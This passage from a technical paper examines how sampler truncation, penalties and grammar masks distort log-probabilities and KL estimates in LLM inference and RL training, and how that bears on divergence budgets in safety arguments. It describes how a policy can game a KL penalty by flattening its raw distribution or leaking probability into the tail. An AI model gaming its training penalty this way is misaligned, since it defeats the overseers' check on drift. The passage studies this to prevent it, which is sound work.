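| Base distribution | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
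| Allowed list | 0.714 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.071 |
| Presence penalty | 0.603 | 0 | 0.298 | 0.099 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.193 |
| Min-p 0.05, top-k 3, top-p 0.9 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.193 |

The engine draws D with probability 0.193, nearly four times its base probability, so D's log-ratio is 1.35 nats. By default, though, vLLM reports D's log-probability from before all these steps, −3.00, instead of its log-probability under q, −1.65.

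vLLM's list of sampler steps has no grammar mask. If an engine applies the mask before the logits reach the sampler, even the "raw" log-probabilities come from the masked distribution, and they hide the cost of the mask.

Some penalties also make it impossible to reconstruct q from probabilities without the logits. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, but SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*, the documentation of another open-source engine, describes a repetition penalty that scales the logits of earlier tokens. Dividing a logit of 2 by 1.2 lowers it by 0.33. Adding 10 to every logit first leaves the base probabilities unchanged, but the same division then lowers that logit by 2, from 12 to 10. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation for its Transformers library, these processing steps receive logits in ordinary sampling but log-probabilities in beam search,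 which tracks several candidate continuations at once. The same repetition penalty can therefore have different effects in the two modes.

### How the order changes the support

With only top-p at 0.9 and T = 2 applied to the same four base probabilities, the order of the two settings determines whether top-p deletes D. If temperature comes first, the probabilities become 0.379, 0.294, 0.208 and 0.120. The top three add up to 0.880, which is short of 0.9, so top-p keeps all four tokens. If temperature comes last, top-p acts on the base probabilities, where the top three add up to 0.95, so it deletes D.

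| Order | Tokens kept | KL(q‖p) | D∞(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature first | 4 | 0.061 | 0.874 | 0.053 |
| Temperature last | 3 | 0.078 | 0.453 | infinite |

The KL divergence of the temperature-last distribution from the temperature-first one is 0.128 nats. The reverse divergence is infinite, even though the two users chose identical settings.

When T is below 1, the KL divergence is infinite in the opposite direction. At T = 0.5, applying temperature first raises the combined probability of A and B from 0.80 to 0.93, so top-p keeps only those two tokens. Applying temperature last still keeps three. Top-p is therefore no longer guaranteed to keep at least its threshold of base probability when a temperature below 1 is applied first.

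For min-p, the effect of the order has an exact formula. With p₁ as the top token's base probability and m as the chosen fraction, a token survives after tempering if

( p(v) / p₁ )^(1/T) ≥ m, or equivalently p(v) / p₁ ≥ m^T

At T = 2, a min-p of 0.05 applied after the temperature keeps the same tokens as a min-p of 0.0025 applied before it. Temperature doesn't change which tokens top-k keeps, because it doesn't change their ranking.

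A filter that runs before top-p can make top-p stricter. With a threshold of 0.82, top-p alone keeps A, B and C. If top-k at 3 runs first and deletes D, renormalizing raises the total for A and B from 0.80 to 0.842, so top-p deletes C as well. vLLM applies top-k first in this way. FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines, does so by default but also has a "joint" option that applies both filters at once, which would keep C. HirokenOvo (2025) proposed switching one program to the joint option because minus-infinity logits slowed the default, but the switch could also change the support.

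Other engines use different orders. The chain in lloyal-agents' *Interface SamplingParams* ends with temperature, and the one on mistral.rs's *Sampling parameters* page ends with penalties.

| Software | Documented order |
| --- | --- |
| vLLM, current | bans, penalties, temperature, min-p, top-k, top-p |
| vLLM, older version | penalties, temperature, top-k and top-p, min-p |
| lloyal-agents | penalties, top-k, typical-p, top-p, min-p, temperature |
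| mistral.rs | temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, penalties |

Upgrading vLLM can shrink the kept set because min-p now runs before top-p. SGLang defines each setting but doesn't specify the order in which they apply. Hugging Face lets users list the steps and applies them in that order, so the order can vary between programs.

Top-k sampling can keep more than k tokens. The standard vLLM code removes only tokens whose logits are strictly below the k-th largest, so all tokens tied for k-th place stay.

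### Empty sets, blocked endings and forced text

Suppose top-k at 2 keeps A and B, and a grammar mask then allows only C and D. No token is left, so q is undefined at that step. Applying the mask first avoids this, because top-k then chooses among valid tokens. Truncation code also usually guards against removing every token. vLLM's top-p always keeps at least one, and several of Hugging Face's filters have a minimum number of tokens to keep, which defaults to 1. These minimums don't help if every logit is already minus infinity when the filter starts, because the token it keeps also has probability zero.

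Two rules can together forbid the whole vocabulary. A minimum-length rule, such as the one in EasyDeL's *logits process* documentation, sets the end token's logit to minus infinity until the response is long enough. If a JSON object is complete before then, the grammar may allow only the end token, which the minimum-length rule still forbids.

If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.99, blocking it makes every other token 100 times as likely and adds 4.6 nats to KL(q‖p) at that step, even though other tokens remain. SGLang warns that its minimum-length setting may cause unintended behavior when the distribution is heavily skewed towards the tokens that end a response. KL(p‖q) is infinite because the base model can stop earlier than the setting allows.

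Forcing the end token also increases the KL divergence. Hugging Face has an option that forces it when a response reaches the maximum length. If the base model gave that token probability 0.001 at that point, forcing it adds 6.9 nats. Cutting the response off and counting it as complete adds nothing.

Software can also force whole passages. SGLang's documentation includes a processor that sets every logit except one to minus infinity, and NVIDIA's *logits processing* documentation has an example that returns a fixed response to any input. A forced passage has probability 1 under q, so both KL(q‖p) and D∞(q‖p) equal minus the logarithm of its base probability. Forcing twenty tokens that each have a base probability of 0.01 adds a total of 92 nats. A developer who forces only the opening of a response can treat it as part of the prompt, so that it adds nothing to either divergence. The reference's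 failure rate must then be calculated from responses that start with the same opening.

### Settings that nobody typed

A request that doesn't mention truncation may still be sampled from a truncated distribution. By default, SGLang reads several sampling settings from the model's generation_config.json file. A server option replaces these with fixed defaults that turn off top-k and top-p. Two servers running the same weights can therefore produce distributions with different supports for the same request. Modular's engine also reads temperature, top-p, top-k, the repetition penalty and length limits from the model's configuration (*SamplingParamsGenerationConfigDefaults*).

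Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, found a case of this in reinforcement learning software. They infer from the code of one framework, Megatron-LM, that its requests omit top-k and the server takes the value from the model's file, which sets it to 20 for Qwen3 models. KL(p‖q) is then infinite even though the training script doesn't set top-k.

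### Raw and processed log-probabilities

vLLM can return values from before or after processing, either as logits or as log-probabilities. The default is raw log-probabilities, but its older version computed them after penalties and temperature, so a log's meaning can depend on the software version.

Suppose top-p keeps 0.96 of the base probability at every step, and a developer uses 1,000 sampled tokens to compare the sampler with a reference model that has the same weights. The result depends on which probabilities they use for the sampler and the reference.

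| Values for the sampled model | Values for the reference | Computed divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processed | Raw | 41 nats |
| Raw | Raw | 0 |
| Processed | Processed | 0 |
| Raw | Processed | −41 nats |

The 41 nats in the first row are the correct KL divergence from the base distribution. The zero in the third row is also correct if the intended reference is the truncated model. The zero in the second row is an error, because both sides leave out the truncation. The last row isn't a KL divergence, since KL can't be negative.

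With any other reference r, the error has a simple form. If p is the sampled model's raw distribution, then averaging over responses drawn from q gives

average of ln( p(y) / r(y) ) = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

An estimate from raw log-probabilities therefore understates the divergence by the amount that decoding added. If the true KL(q‖r) is 50 nats and decoding added 41 of them, the estimate is 9 nats, and the system appears to meet a budget of 10 nats.

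vLLM's "processed" log-probabilities can also be misleading. When every request in a batch uses greedy decoding, vLLM computes them with a softmax over the logits after applying bans and penalties. If the top token has probability 0.5, its reported log-probability is −0.69, but the correct value is 0 because greedy decoding always chooses that token.

Hugging Face calls its processed values "scores" and its unprocessed ones "logits". By default the scores aren't normalized, so their exponentials don't add up to 1. Using them as log-probabilities shifts every log-ratio at a step by the same unknown amount. Applying a log-softmax first removes this shift.

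Requesting processed values also slows vLLM down, because FlashInfer doesn't return post-truncation values and vLLM has to fall back to its ordinary code.

### Infinities and not-a-number values

If q can produce a token whose logit is minus infinity under r, the log-ratio is plus infinity, which is mathematically correct. Besides the subtraction of one minus infinity from another, which happens when both distributions have deleted a token, two other calculations give "not a number":

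- Multiplying zero by an infinite log-ratio, when a program sums over the whole vocabulary and q has deleted a token. The term should be zero, so the program has to skip it.
- Taking the softmax of an empty set. Softmax code normally subtracts the largest logit from all the others first, and here that logit is itself minus infinity.

Rounding can produce infinities when the exact values are finite. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero, so a program that computes a probability of e⁻¹¹⁰ and then takes its logarithm gets minus infinity instead of −110. In the 16-bit format fp16, even a probability of one in 100 million rounds to zero. Computing the log-softmax directly, as vLLM does, avoids this.

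Low temperatures make such rounding more likely, so software can remove tokens from the support even though temperature scaling preserves it in exact arithmetic. Suppose a token is 11 nats below the top one at T = 1, or about 60,000 times less likely. At T = 0.1 the gap grows to 110 nats, and a sampler using 32-bit probabilities can never draw the token.

Some programs hide infinities. Hugging Face's filters let the user choose the value that replaces a deleted token's logit. If that value is −10,000 instead of minus infinity, the sampler still never draws the token, but the token's log-ratio becomes finite, at around 10,000 nats, a number that reflects only the choice of filler. The library also has a processor that removes infinite and not-a-number values so that generation doesn't crash, and a log made after this step no longer shows where they were. FlashInfer can check for not-a-number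 values, but the check is off by default.

Minus infinity doesn't always mean that a token is impossible, either. When requests ask for the log-probabilities of different numbers of tokens, vLLM fills the empty slots in the shorter lists with minus infinity.

### When the learner deletes a token the engine sampled

In reinforcement learning, an engine typically generates responses, called rollouts, and a separate copy of the model, called the learner, recomputes their probabilities before updating its weights. If the engine truncates, the learner can apply the same truncation rule to its own logits. The engine and learner use the same weights but round differently, so one may keep a token near the cutoff that the other removes.

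Wang and colleagues sampled with vLLM, using top-k at 20 followed by top-p at 0.95, and found that about 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside the learner's recomputed kept set. Without a correction, the learner gives each such token probability zero, so its log-ratio is infinite.

At that rate, if misses were independent, a response of 2,048 tokens, the limit for their smaller model, would have a 0.9994^2048 ≈ 0.29 chance of containing none, so about 70% of such responses would have an infinite log-ratio. The share would be 26% at 500 tokens and 99% at 8,192 tokens, the limit for their larger model. Misses probably cluster in passages where many tokens lie near the cutoff, which would leave more responses unaffected. But a single infinite value makes the average over a batch infinite, and their smaller model trained on 128 responses per step.

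As in the earlier example of two nearly equal models under top-p, the divergence is infinite although the models themselves barely differ.

Wang and colleagues add the sampled token to the learner's kept set before renormalizing. Suppose the learner keeps A and B, with probabilities 0.500 and 0.451, but the engine sampled C, which has probability 0.049 under the learner. The learner renormalizes over all three tokens and gives C a log-probability of −3.02 instead of minus infinity.

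This makes every log-ratio finite, but the learner's values no longer form a probability distribution. When the engine samples A or B, the learner still divides by 0.951, which gives 0.526 and 0.474. With 0.049 for C, the values sum to 1.049. An average log-ratio based on these values isn't exactly a KL divergence and can fall slightly below zero. Some training systems avoid the problem by saving the engine's kept set and reusing it in the learner.

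### What a log has to record

To estimate KL(q‖r) from samples, a developer needs the log-probability of each sampled token under q and under r. They can compute r's values later by running the reference on the same tokens. Recovering q's values later is much harder, so the log should contain:

- The token IDs of the prompt and the whole response, including the end token. Text isn't enough, because SGLang by default trims stop words and removes special tokens.
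- Each sampled token's log-probability after all processing, normalized, and its raw log-probability. A vLLM server set to return one kind doesn't return the other, so getting both may take a second run of the model, with slightly different rounding.
- The kept set at each step, or at least its total base probability.
- The final value of every setting, including inherited ones, and the order in which the engine applied them.
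- The grammar, allowed and banned tokens, biases, length rules and any forced text.
- The exact weights, the numerical precision and the versions of the engine and its sampling library.
- The reason each response ended: an end token, a stop word or the length limit.

The sampled tokens' log-probabilities can be used to estimate KL(q‖r), but they can't establish the max-divergence, because the token with the largest ratio q/r may not appear in the sample. Bounding the max-divergence at a given step requires the full distributions at that step, or a decoding rule that limits the ratio in advance.

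## KL penalties in reinforcement learning when rollouts are not raw samples

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that its responses earn more reward. The reward may come from a program that checks answers or from a second model that predicts human ratings. Training that pursues reward alone can produce strange text. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, written for an earlier version of its training library TRL, mentions responses full of exclamation marks or emojis. Many training systems therefore subtract a penalty:

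total reward = task reward − β · KL(policy‖reference)

The reference r is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence from it. The formula assumes that rollouts come from the policy's raw distribution p. If the engine truncates p, they come from the truncated distribution q instead, and the usual estimators can return a number that is neither KL(p‖r) nor KL(q‖r).

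### Estimating KL from the sampled token

Computing the exact KL at one step means summing over the whole vocabulary. To save memory, most training code uses only the sampled token v, with one of two estimators:

k1 = ln( p(v) / r(v) )

k3 = r(v)/p(v) − 1 + ln( p(v) / r(v) )

If v is sampled from p, the average of k1 is KL(p‖r) by definition. The extra terms in k3 average to zero, because multiplying r(v)/p(v) by p(v) and summing over the vocabulary gives 1. These terms usually make the estimate less noisy, and k3 is never negative, since x − 1 is never less than ln x. But as Amini and colleagues point out, they average to zero only if the sampler can produce everything the reference can, a condition that truncation breaks.

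Suppose the vocabulary has twelve tokens. The reference gives two of them probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 and the other ten 0.01 each. The policy gives the same two tokens 0.4 and 0.2, and the other ten 0.04 each. With raw sampling, 60% of draws land on the top two tokens, where k1 is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. The other 40% land in the tail, where k1 is ln(0.04/0.01) = 1.386. The average is 0.311 nats, which equals the raw KL. A small batch may contain too few tail tokens and give a negative estimate, but more samples will correct it.

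Top-2 sampling removes the tail draws altogether. Every sampled token now has a k1 of −0.405, and more samples no longer help.

### What the estimators measure under truncation

Let S be the kept set, and let r_S be the reference restricted to S and renormalized. For every token in S, p(v) = p(S) · q(v) and r(v) = r(S) · r_S(v), so the average of k1 over truncated rollouts is

KL(q‖r_S) + ln( p(S) / r(S) )

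The KL term compares the truncated policy with the reference truncated to the same tokens, and it can't be negative. The logarithm compares how much probability the two raw models put on those tokens. It is negative whenever the policy puts less there than the reference does, and it can outweigh the KL term. For k3, the same substitution gives

KL(q‖r_S) + x − 1 − ln x, with x = r(S) / p(S)

which is never negative. In the example, the policy splits its kept probability two to one and so does the reference, so q and r_S are identical and only the terms for the kept mass remain.

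| Quantity in the twelve-token example | Nats |
| --- | --- |
| KL(p‖r), raw policy from raw reference | 0.311 |
| KL(q‖r), sampled text from raw reference | 0.105 |
| KL(q‖r_S), both truncated to the same two tokens | 0 |
| Average k1 on truncated rollouts, raw probabilities | −0.405 |
| Average k3 on truncated rollouts, raw probabilities | 0.095 |

The first three rows each give the correct value of some quantity, but the k1 value is not correct for any of them. The k3 value could pass for a small KL, but it is close to 0.105 only by coincidence. If the policy matched the reference on the top two tokens and moved almost all of the remaining 0.1 of probability onto a single tail token, both k1 and k3 would be zero on top-2 rollouts, while the raw KL would be about 0.23 nats.

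Using the sampler's own probabilities for the policy corrects k1 but not k3. With q in place of p, k1 is ln((2/3)/0.6) = 0.105 for both tokens, which is exactly KL(q‖r). But k3 gives 0.9 − 1 + 0.105 = 0.005, which is too low by 0.1, the reference probability of the tokens that the sampler can't produce. The penalty can therefore be wrong even when the log records the processed probabilities correctly.

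At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so p(S) = r(S) and k1 with raw probabilities is zero. The error appears only as the policy diverges from the reference, so it is easy to miss in a short test run.

### Earning reward from a negative KL

The training code subtracts β times the estimated KL from the reward, so a negative estimate increases the reward. Hugging Face warns in its FAQ that exploiting this can be much easier than learning the task. With top-k sampling, a policy can flatten its raw distribution so that the kept tokens have lower probabilities than under the reference, but the sampler still chooses them.

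In the twelve-token example, the policy can do this without changing its output. It can lower the probabilities of the two top tokens to 2/13 and 1/13 and raise that of each tail token to just under 1/13. Top-2 sampling still produces the same two tokens in the same proportions, but k1 falls to −1.36 nats per token. Over a 32-token response, k1 totals −44 nats, which adds 4.4 units of reward when β = 0.1.

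The average of k1 at a step can't be lower than ln p(S), because KL(q‖r_S) is at least zero and r(S) is at most 1. Top-p at 0.95 keeps at least 0.95 of the probability mass, which limits the exploit to 0.051 nats per token. Top-k at 50 keeps at least 0.001 of the mass with the earlier 50,000-token vocabulary, which limits the exploit to 6.9 nats per token.

The FAQ's other example is a minimum-length rule, which blocks the end token. The FAQ attributes the exploit to a policy that gives the end token a very low probability, but this makes the sampled tokens more probable and k1 larger. The exploit actually requires a very high probability for the blocked end token. If the policy gives it 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, with the other tokens in the same proportions under both, each sampled token contributes ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2 nats to k1 until the rule stops applying.

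Whether the policy learns the exploit depends on how the penalty enters the update. If the code subtracts k1 from the reward as a constant, a negative value makes the sampled token more likely, which shrinks the gap from the reference at that step. But earlier tokens also receive credit for the added reward, so the policy can learn to steer towards prefixes where its probabilities are furthest below the reference's.

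Other code adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even with exact sampling. For k1, the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. For k3 at a single step, it averages to the gradient of KL(r‖p), the divergence in the opposite direction. The paper recommends alternatives, including differentiating half the square of k1, which gives the gradient of KL(p‖r).

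Differentiating k1 is harmful when rollouts are truncated. The reference's probabilities don't depend on the policy's weights, so only the gradient of ln p(v) remains, and its average over q is the gradient of ln p(S). Minimizing the penalty therefore lowers p(S), moving probability from tokens the sampler can choose to tokens it can't, regardless of the reference's probabilities. In the example, differentiating k3 instead raises p(S) towards the reference's 0.9, but k3 still doesn't depend on how the policy distributes probability within the tail.

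The FAQ recommended turning off top-k, top-p and the minimum length. TRL's current defaults for GRPO, the group-based method compared with power sampling, also avoid truncation, but they drop the KL penalty too. Mintlify's *GRPO Trainer*, a hosted version of the documentation, lists defaults of 1 for top-p and temperature and 0 for β. When β is 0, TRL doesn't load a reference model.

The problem returns if a user lowers top-p and sets β above zero. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average KL from the reference among the logged metrics. But GRPO implementations typically estimate KL with k3, which can't be negative, so the negative values that the FAQ describes as a warning sign may never appear.

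### Why importance ratios don't fix it

Training systems often learn from responses sampled by a slightly older policy or by an engine with different rounding. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each sample's contribution by the learner's probability divided by the sampler's. For any function f of the sampled token, the average over q of

( p(v) / q(v) ) · f(v)

equals the average of f over p, provided that q gives positive probability to every token that p can produce. Under truncation the sum covers only S, and no finite weight can recover a token that never appears.

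For every kept token, the ratio p(v)/q(v) is p(S), which is 0.6 in the example. Multiplying k1 by this ratio changes it from −0.405 to −0.243. The true value is 0.311, and the missing 0.555 nats come entirely from the tail. If the engine reports raw log-probabilities, as vLLM does by default, the computed ratio is 1 and k1 stays the same.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on the same support condition in *Stale but Stable*. Many reinforcement learning methods limit how far the ratio of the learner's token probability to the sampler's may move from 1. If every token's ratio stays within ε of 1, the total variation distance between learner and sampler is at most ε/2. This bound doesn't apply when the learner gives probability to tokens that the sampler has deleted, because those tokens have no finite ratio. They also note that limiting the *sampled* token's ratio doesn't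 control the rest of the distribution, even with full support.

Ratios for whole responses are worse than ratios for single tokens because they multiply the kept masses at every step, which gives more weight to responses in which truncation removed little. Wang, Steeves and Liu construct a two-token example in which every response has the same advantage (the weight that makes the update raise or lower a response's probability). Truncation makes the expected update lower the policy's entropy. Single-token ratios roughly halve this effect, but the whole-response ratio reverses its sign and makes it almost four times as large.

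### Giving the learner the same support

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a correction called "Keep Sampling Mask". The engine saves the set of tokens that survived truncation at each step. When the learner computes its probabilities, it sets all other logits to minus infinity, so both distributions have the same support. The method keeps truncation because truncation prevents extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. The report says that top-p sampling with saved masks kept the language of responses consistent, but gives no measurements.

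The learner can instead apply the truncation rule to its own logits. This needs no extra data from the engine, but rounding sometimes moves a sampled token outside the recomputed set, as the previous section described. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.logits sampling utils* documents such a filter, based on vLLM's code. The filter processes tokens in chunks because a full table of logits for a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens can exhaust memory.

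Both methods make the learner's distribution equal to q, apart from rounding and later weight updates. The gradient of ln q(v) then averages to zero over rollouts, as the gradient of ln p(v) does with raw sampling.

The KL penalty requires a separate decision about whether to mask the reference too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes applying the masks to the policy and doesn't mention the reference. If only the policy is masked, k1 estimates KL(q‖r) correctly, but k3 is too low on average by 1 − r(S). The paper uses k3 multiplied by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's. This weighting corrects the gradient for responses sampled from an older policy. It also prevents the very large updates that ordinary k3 produces when a sampled token is far less likely under the policy than under the reference, but it doesn't remove the 1 − r(S) error.

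If the reference gets the same mask, both estimators average to KL(q‖r_S), which is finite and never negative. But this omits −ln r(S), the divergence added by confining the output to S. Suppose S contains the policy's two most likely tokens, which are equally likely under the policy, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.01. After both distributions are renormalized over S, the KL between them is zero, but the masked policy's KL from the raw reference is −ln 0.02, or 3.9 nats. With the mask on both sides, a policy can therefore move to text that the reference would almost never produce without being penalized. k1 with a masked policy and an unmasked reference does penalize this move, because it includes −ln r(S).

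The simpler option is not to truncate rollouts. Yang, Shi and colleagues did this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, setting temperature and top-p to 1 and disabling top-k, and kept a KL penalty with β = 0.001. They report that another model, MAI-Thinking-1, uses saved masks, but they didn't compare the two approaches. The measured KL between their learner and engine stayed around 0.001, so rounding and software differences remain even when the supports match. The drawback, which DeepSeek-AI wanted to avoid, is that the engine will sometimes sample a very unlikely token and the learner will train on it.

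### What the mismatch does to training

Wang, Steeves and Liu tested what happens when the engine truncates and the learner doesn't. They used group-based training on mathematics problems. The engine samples eight responses to each problem, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but the loss counts every token, so longer responses have more influence.

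Take a group of two, with one correct response of 100 tokens and one failure of 300. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the average over tokens is −0.25. With exact sampling, a constant shift like this has no effect on average. With truncated sampling, a shift of c gives an expected update of

−c · ∇KL(q‖p) = c · ∇ ln p(S)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. A negative c therefore moves probability out of the kept set, just as differentiating k1 does. Wang, Steeves and Liu prove that, for small updates in a simplified setting, this raises the policy's entropy under top-k, top-p, min-p or a temperature below 1, while a positive c lowers it. Temperatures above 1 without truncation reverse both effects.

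The largest runs used a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model and sampled with top-k at 20 followed by top-p at 0.95. All started from a model that had trained for 20 steps with truncated rollouts and no correction, and continued for ten more steps, with four random seeds per setup. The starting model solved 78.7% of held-out problems. The table shows final accuracy and the change in entropy per token.

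| Setup | Held-out problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Entropy change (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated, no correction | 75.3% | 85.0% | 36.9% | +0.215 |
| Truncated, average advantage set to zero | 83.5% | 92.4% | 48.8% | +0.016 |
| Truncated, learner renormalized | 84.2% | 91.5% | 50.0% | +0.035 |
| No truncation | 84.0% | 92.2% | 49.6% | +0.007 |

Renormalizing the learner raised the score on held-out problems by 8.8 points compared with no correction (95% interval 2.6 to 15.1). Part of this gain may be recovery from damage during the first 20 steps, since every run started from the same uncorrected model. Every test used the truncated sampler, even for the model trained without truncation, which still did as well as the renormalized one.

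Longer runs with a 2-billion-parameter model failed without a correction. When responses that hit the length limit were counted as failures, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. With a renormalized learner, accuracy reached 69.2% at step 100.

Setting the average advantage to zero only postponed the failure by 17 or 18 steps. Failed responses pass through more uncertain prefixes, where truncation removes more probability, so the pushes at different prefixes don't cancel. Under top-k, moving probability out of the kept set also makes the next push stronger. Top-p limits this effect because it keeps a minimum probability mass. With top-p alone, entropy peaked at 1.4 to 1.7 nats instead of 4.5 to 7.3. Choosing each group's baseline so that the pushes cancelled at every step also prevented the failure, and final accuracy was 68.7%.

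A test of importance ratios also used the 2-billion-parameter model. Leaving responses without a verifiable answer out of the loss lowered entropy, while counting them as failures raised it. The difference was 0.021 nats per step under truncation. Exact token-level ratios left 98% of this difference, while renormalizing the learner or turning off truncation removed it, apart from a remainder of 3–4% in the opposite direction. The ratios had little effect because they multiply the push at each prefix by the kept mass there, which averaged 0.99. A kept mass of 0.99 adds only 0.01 nats to KL(q‖p) at a single step, but the push repeats at every token and every update.

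The size of the effect varies between models. OLMo-3-7B showed changes in the same direction but only about an eighth as large, although truncation changed its distribution by a similar amount.

None of these runs had a KL penalty, so they show that truncated rollouts can damage training without one, but not how wrong a penalty would have been or whether it would have prevented the failures. As probability leaves the kept set, ln p(S) falls and so does k1, so a k1 penalty might have counted this drift as movement towards the reference, whereas a k3 penalty in the loss would probably have pushed some of the probability back into the set. The runs by Yang, Shi and colleagues had a penalty but no truncation, so they don't answer the question either.

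### How common the problem is

Wang, Steeves and Liu also read the source code of 19 trainers in 18 reinforcement learning frameworks. Most sample without truncation by default, but eleven don't correct for truncation if a user turns it on. Four correct for it automatically, one of them only for top-p, and three offer a correction that is off by default. The remaining trainer, in torchtitan, rejects top-p settings below 1. ROLL was the clearest case of a risky default, with temperature 0.95, top-p 0.7, top-k 50 and no correction for any of them. TRL's standard GRPO trainer has no correction, while its asynchronous version saves and reuses the engine's masks.

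They also collected 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes, but left 18 out of the count because they had searched for those specifically among frameworks that truncate by default.

| Sampler used for training | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| No truncation, and the learner uses the same temperature | 46 |
| Truncation with a correction | 2 |
| Truncation without a correction | 5 |
| A temperature that the learner doesn't apply | 2 |
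| Not disclosed | 50 |

Of the 55 that disclosed their sampler, 7 (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch. This figure mainly describes public recipes, since most reports on large models don't disclose the training sampler. The top-p and top-k values that developers publish for a model are usually for evaluation or use and don't show how they trained it.

The survey includes a test by TRL's contributors with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 300 steps with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 512, entropy was 3.63 nats, compared with 0.69 without top-p and 0.54 with a renormalized learner. The uncorrected run already used importance ratios against the truncated distribution. Each setup was run only once, but the results agree with the 2-billion-parameter experiments.

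### A masked policy with an unmasked reference

A grammar mask causes the same mismatch and can remove much more probability than top-p. *GrammarRL* trains a model to give better answers within a grammar, without labelled examples. For each input, the masked policy samples three responses, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each response by both how likely the response is given the input and how likely the input is given the response. The update compares each response's score with the average of the other three.

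The engine applies the mask only when generating. The rewards and the loss use unmasked probabilities, because renormalizing at every step can give a high probability to a valid string that the model considers very unlikely. This is a good reason for the rewards, but it causes trouble for the penalty, which is β times

ln p(y) − ln r(y)

for each response y. This is k1 for a whole response, with raw probabilities on both sides, so it has the error described in the previous section: over masked samples, it understates KL(q‖r) by KL(q‖p), where q is now the masked policy. The policy and reference are identical at the start, so the penalty is zero for every response, however far the mask has moved the output from the reference. In the five-bit example from the section on grammars, the masked distribution is 2 bits from the base model, and the penalty would be zero there too.

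*GrammarRL*'s loss includes this penalty directly. If the training code differentiates it as written, ln r(y) drops out of the gradient, and the penalty is equivalent to lowering every response's advantage by β. With masked samples, this lowers the total probability of the tokens that the grammar allows, so the penalty pushes the model towards invalid output rather than the reference. The beam-search response adds another distortion because it isn't a random sample from any of these distributions. The reward is mostly what keeps the policy close to the reference, since it includes the reference's log-probability of the response.

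Training still raised scores with greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained model under the same grammar, across three tasks and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gain was on Gloss, a task of translating English into sign-language notation, where the smallest model's score rose from 0.342 to 0.570.

Using only the reward for likelihood under the reference sometimes made results worse. On a text classification task, the smallest model's score fell from 0.384 to 0.288. The paper's ablations vary the number of samples, the beam width and the mix of rewards, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect.

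### Truncating the sum instead of the sampler

Some KL estimators also use the k most probable tokens, but they do so to save memory. Amini and colleagues proposed calculating the exact next-token KL at every prefix in a sampled response. This removes the noise from sampling the next token, and in their tests with GPT-2 it made training more stable and more often gave the best trade-off between reward and KL. With truncated rollouts, this method would correctly give 0.311 nats in the twelve-token example. But it calculates the raw policy's KL at prefixes sampled from the truncated policy, so summing the steps gives neither KL(p‖r) nor KL(q‖r) for whole responses.

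The exact calculation is expensive. For 32 responses of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of about 152,000, the table of probabilities takes about 37 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, reduce this to about 4 megabytes with an estimator called TIKE, which adds up

p(v) · ln( p(v) / r(v) )

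over only the policy's 16 most probable tokens. The engine can still sample from the full vocabulary. The sum omits the tail, whose contribution has no fixed sign, and the total can be negative even with exact sampling. In the twelve-token example, a sum over the top two tokens gives −0.243 nats.

Tokens outside the top 16 can account for most of the KL divergence even when they hold little probability. Suppose the policy puts 1% of its probability on this tail and the reference puts only 0.01% there, while both have the same relative probabilities within the top 16 and within the tail. The true KL is 0.036 nats, but the sum over the top 16 tokens is −0.010. Wang, Jin and colleagues argue that the tail is usually negligible because the top 16 tokens hold nearly all the probability, but that is also true in this example.

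A policy could therefore lower its penalty by moving probability into the tail. The paper calls this risk "probability leakage" and suggests always including the sampled token in the sum. Adding one term that treats the whole tail as a single token would be more reliable. The sum would then be the KL divergence between two coarser distributions, so it couldn't be negative and, by the data-processing inequality, couldn't exceed the true value.

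TIKE also multiplies the sum by an importance ratio to correct for responses sampled from an older policy. The ratio averages 1 only if the older policy could sample every token that the current one can. If the rollouts are truncated but the learner's probabilities aren't, the average ratio is the kept mass, so the estimate shrinks by that factor too.

Wang, Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 500 steps with β = 0.001 and compared TIKE with the single-token estimators. The differences were small, and TIKE didn't always score higher. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.4% with k1, 65.3% with k3 and 66.4% with the squared estimator. With TIKE, it averaged 66.9% using the top 8 tokens and 65.5% using the top 16. Because β was so small, benchmark accuracy is weak evidence of how well any of these estimators measures the divergence.

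## Choosing the reference distribution for a divergence budget

A safety argument uses a divergence budget to bound the system's failure rate, starting from a failure rate measured on the reference. The reference therefore has to be the distribution used for that measurement. In training, the reference for a KL penalty only needs to steer the policy well.

From here on, p is the raw distribution of a base model, and q is the decoded distribution of a new system, usually a policy that a developer trained from the base model and now samples with its own settings. There are four natural candidates for the reference r:

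- the raw base model, p
- the base model under its own deployed settings
- the base model restricted, at each step, to the tokens that the new system keeps
- the base model conditioned on the required format, which is the grammar-conditional distribution

### Matching the reference to the evidence

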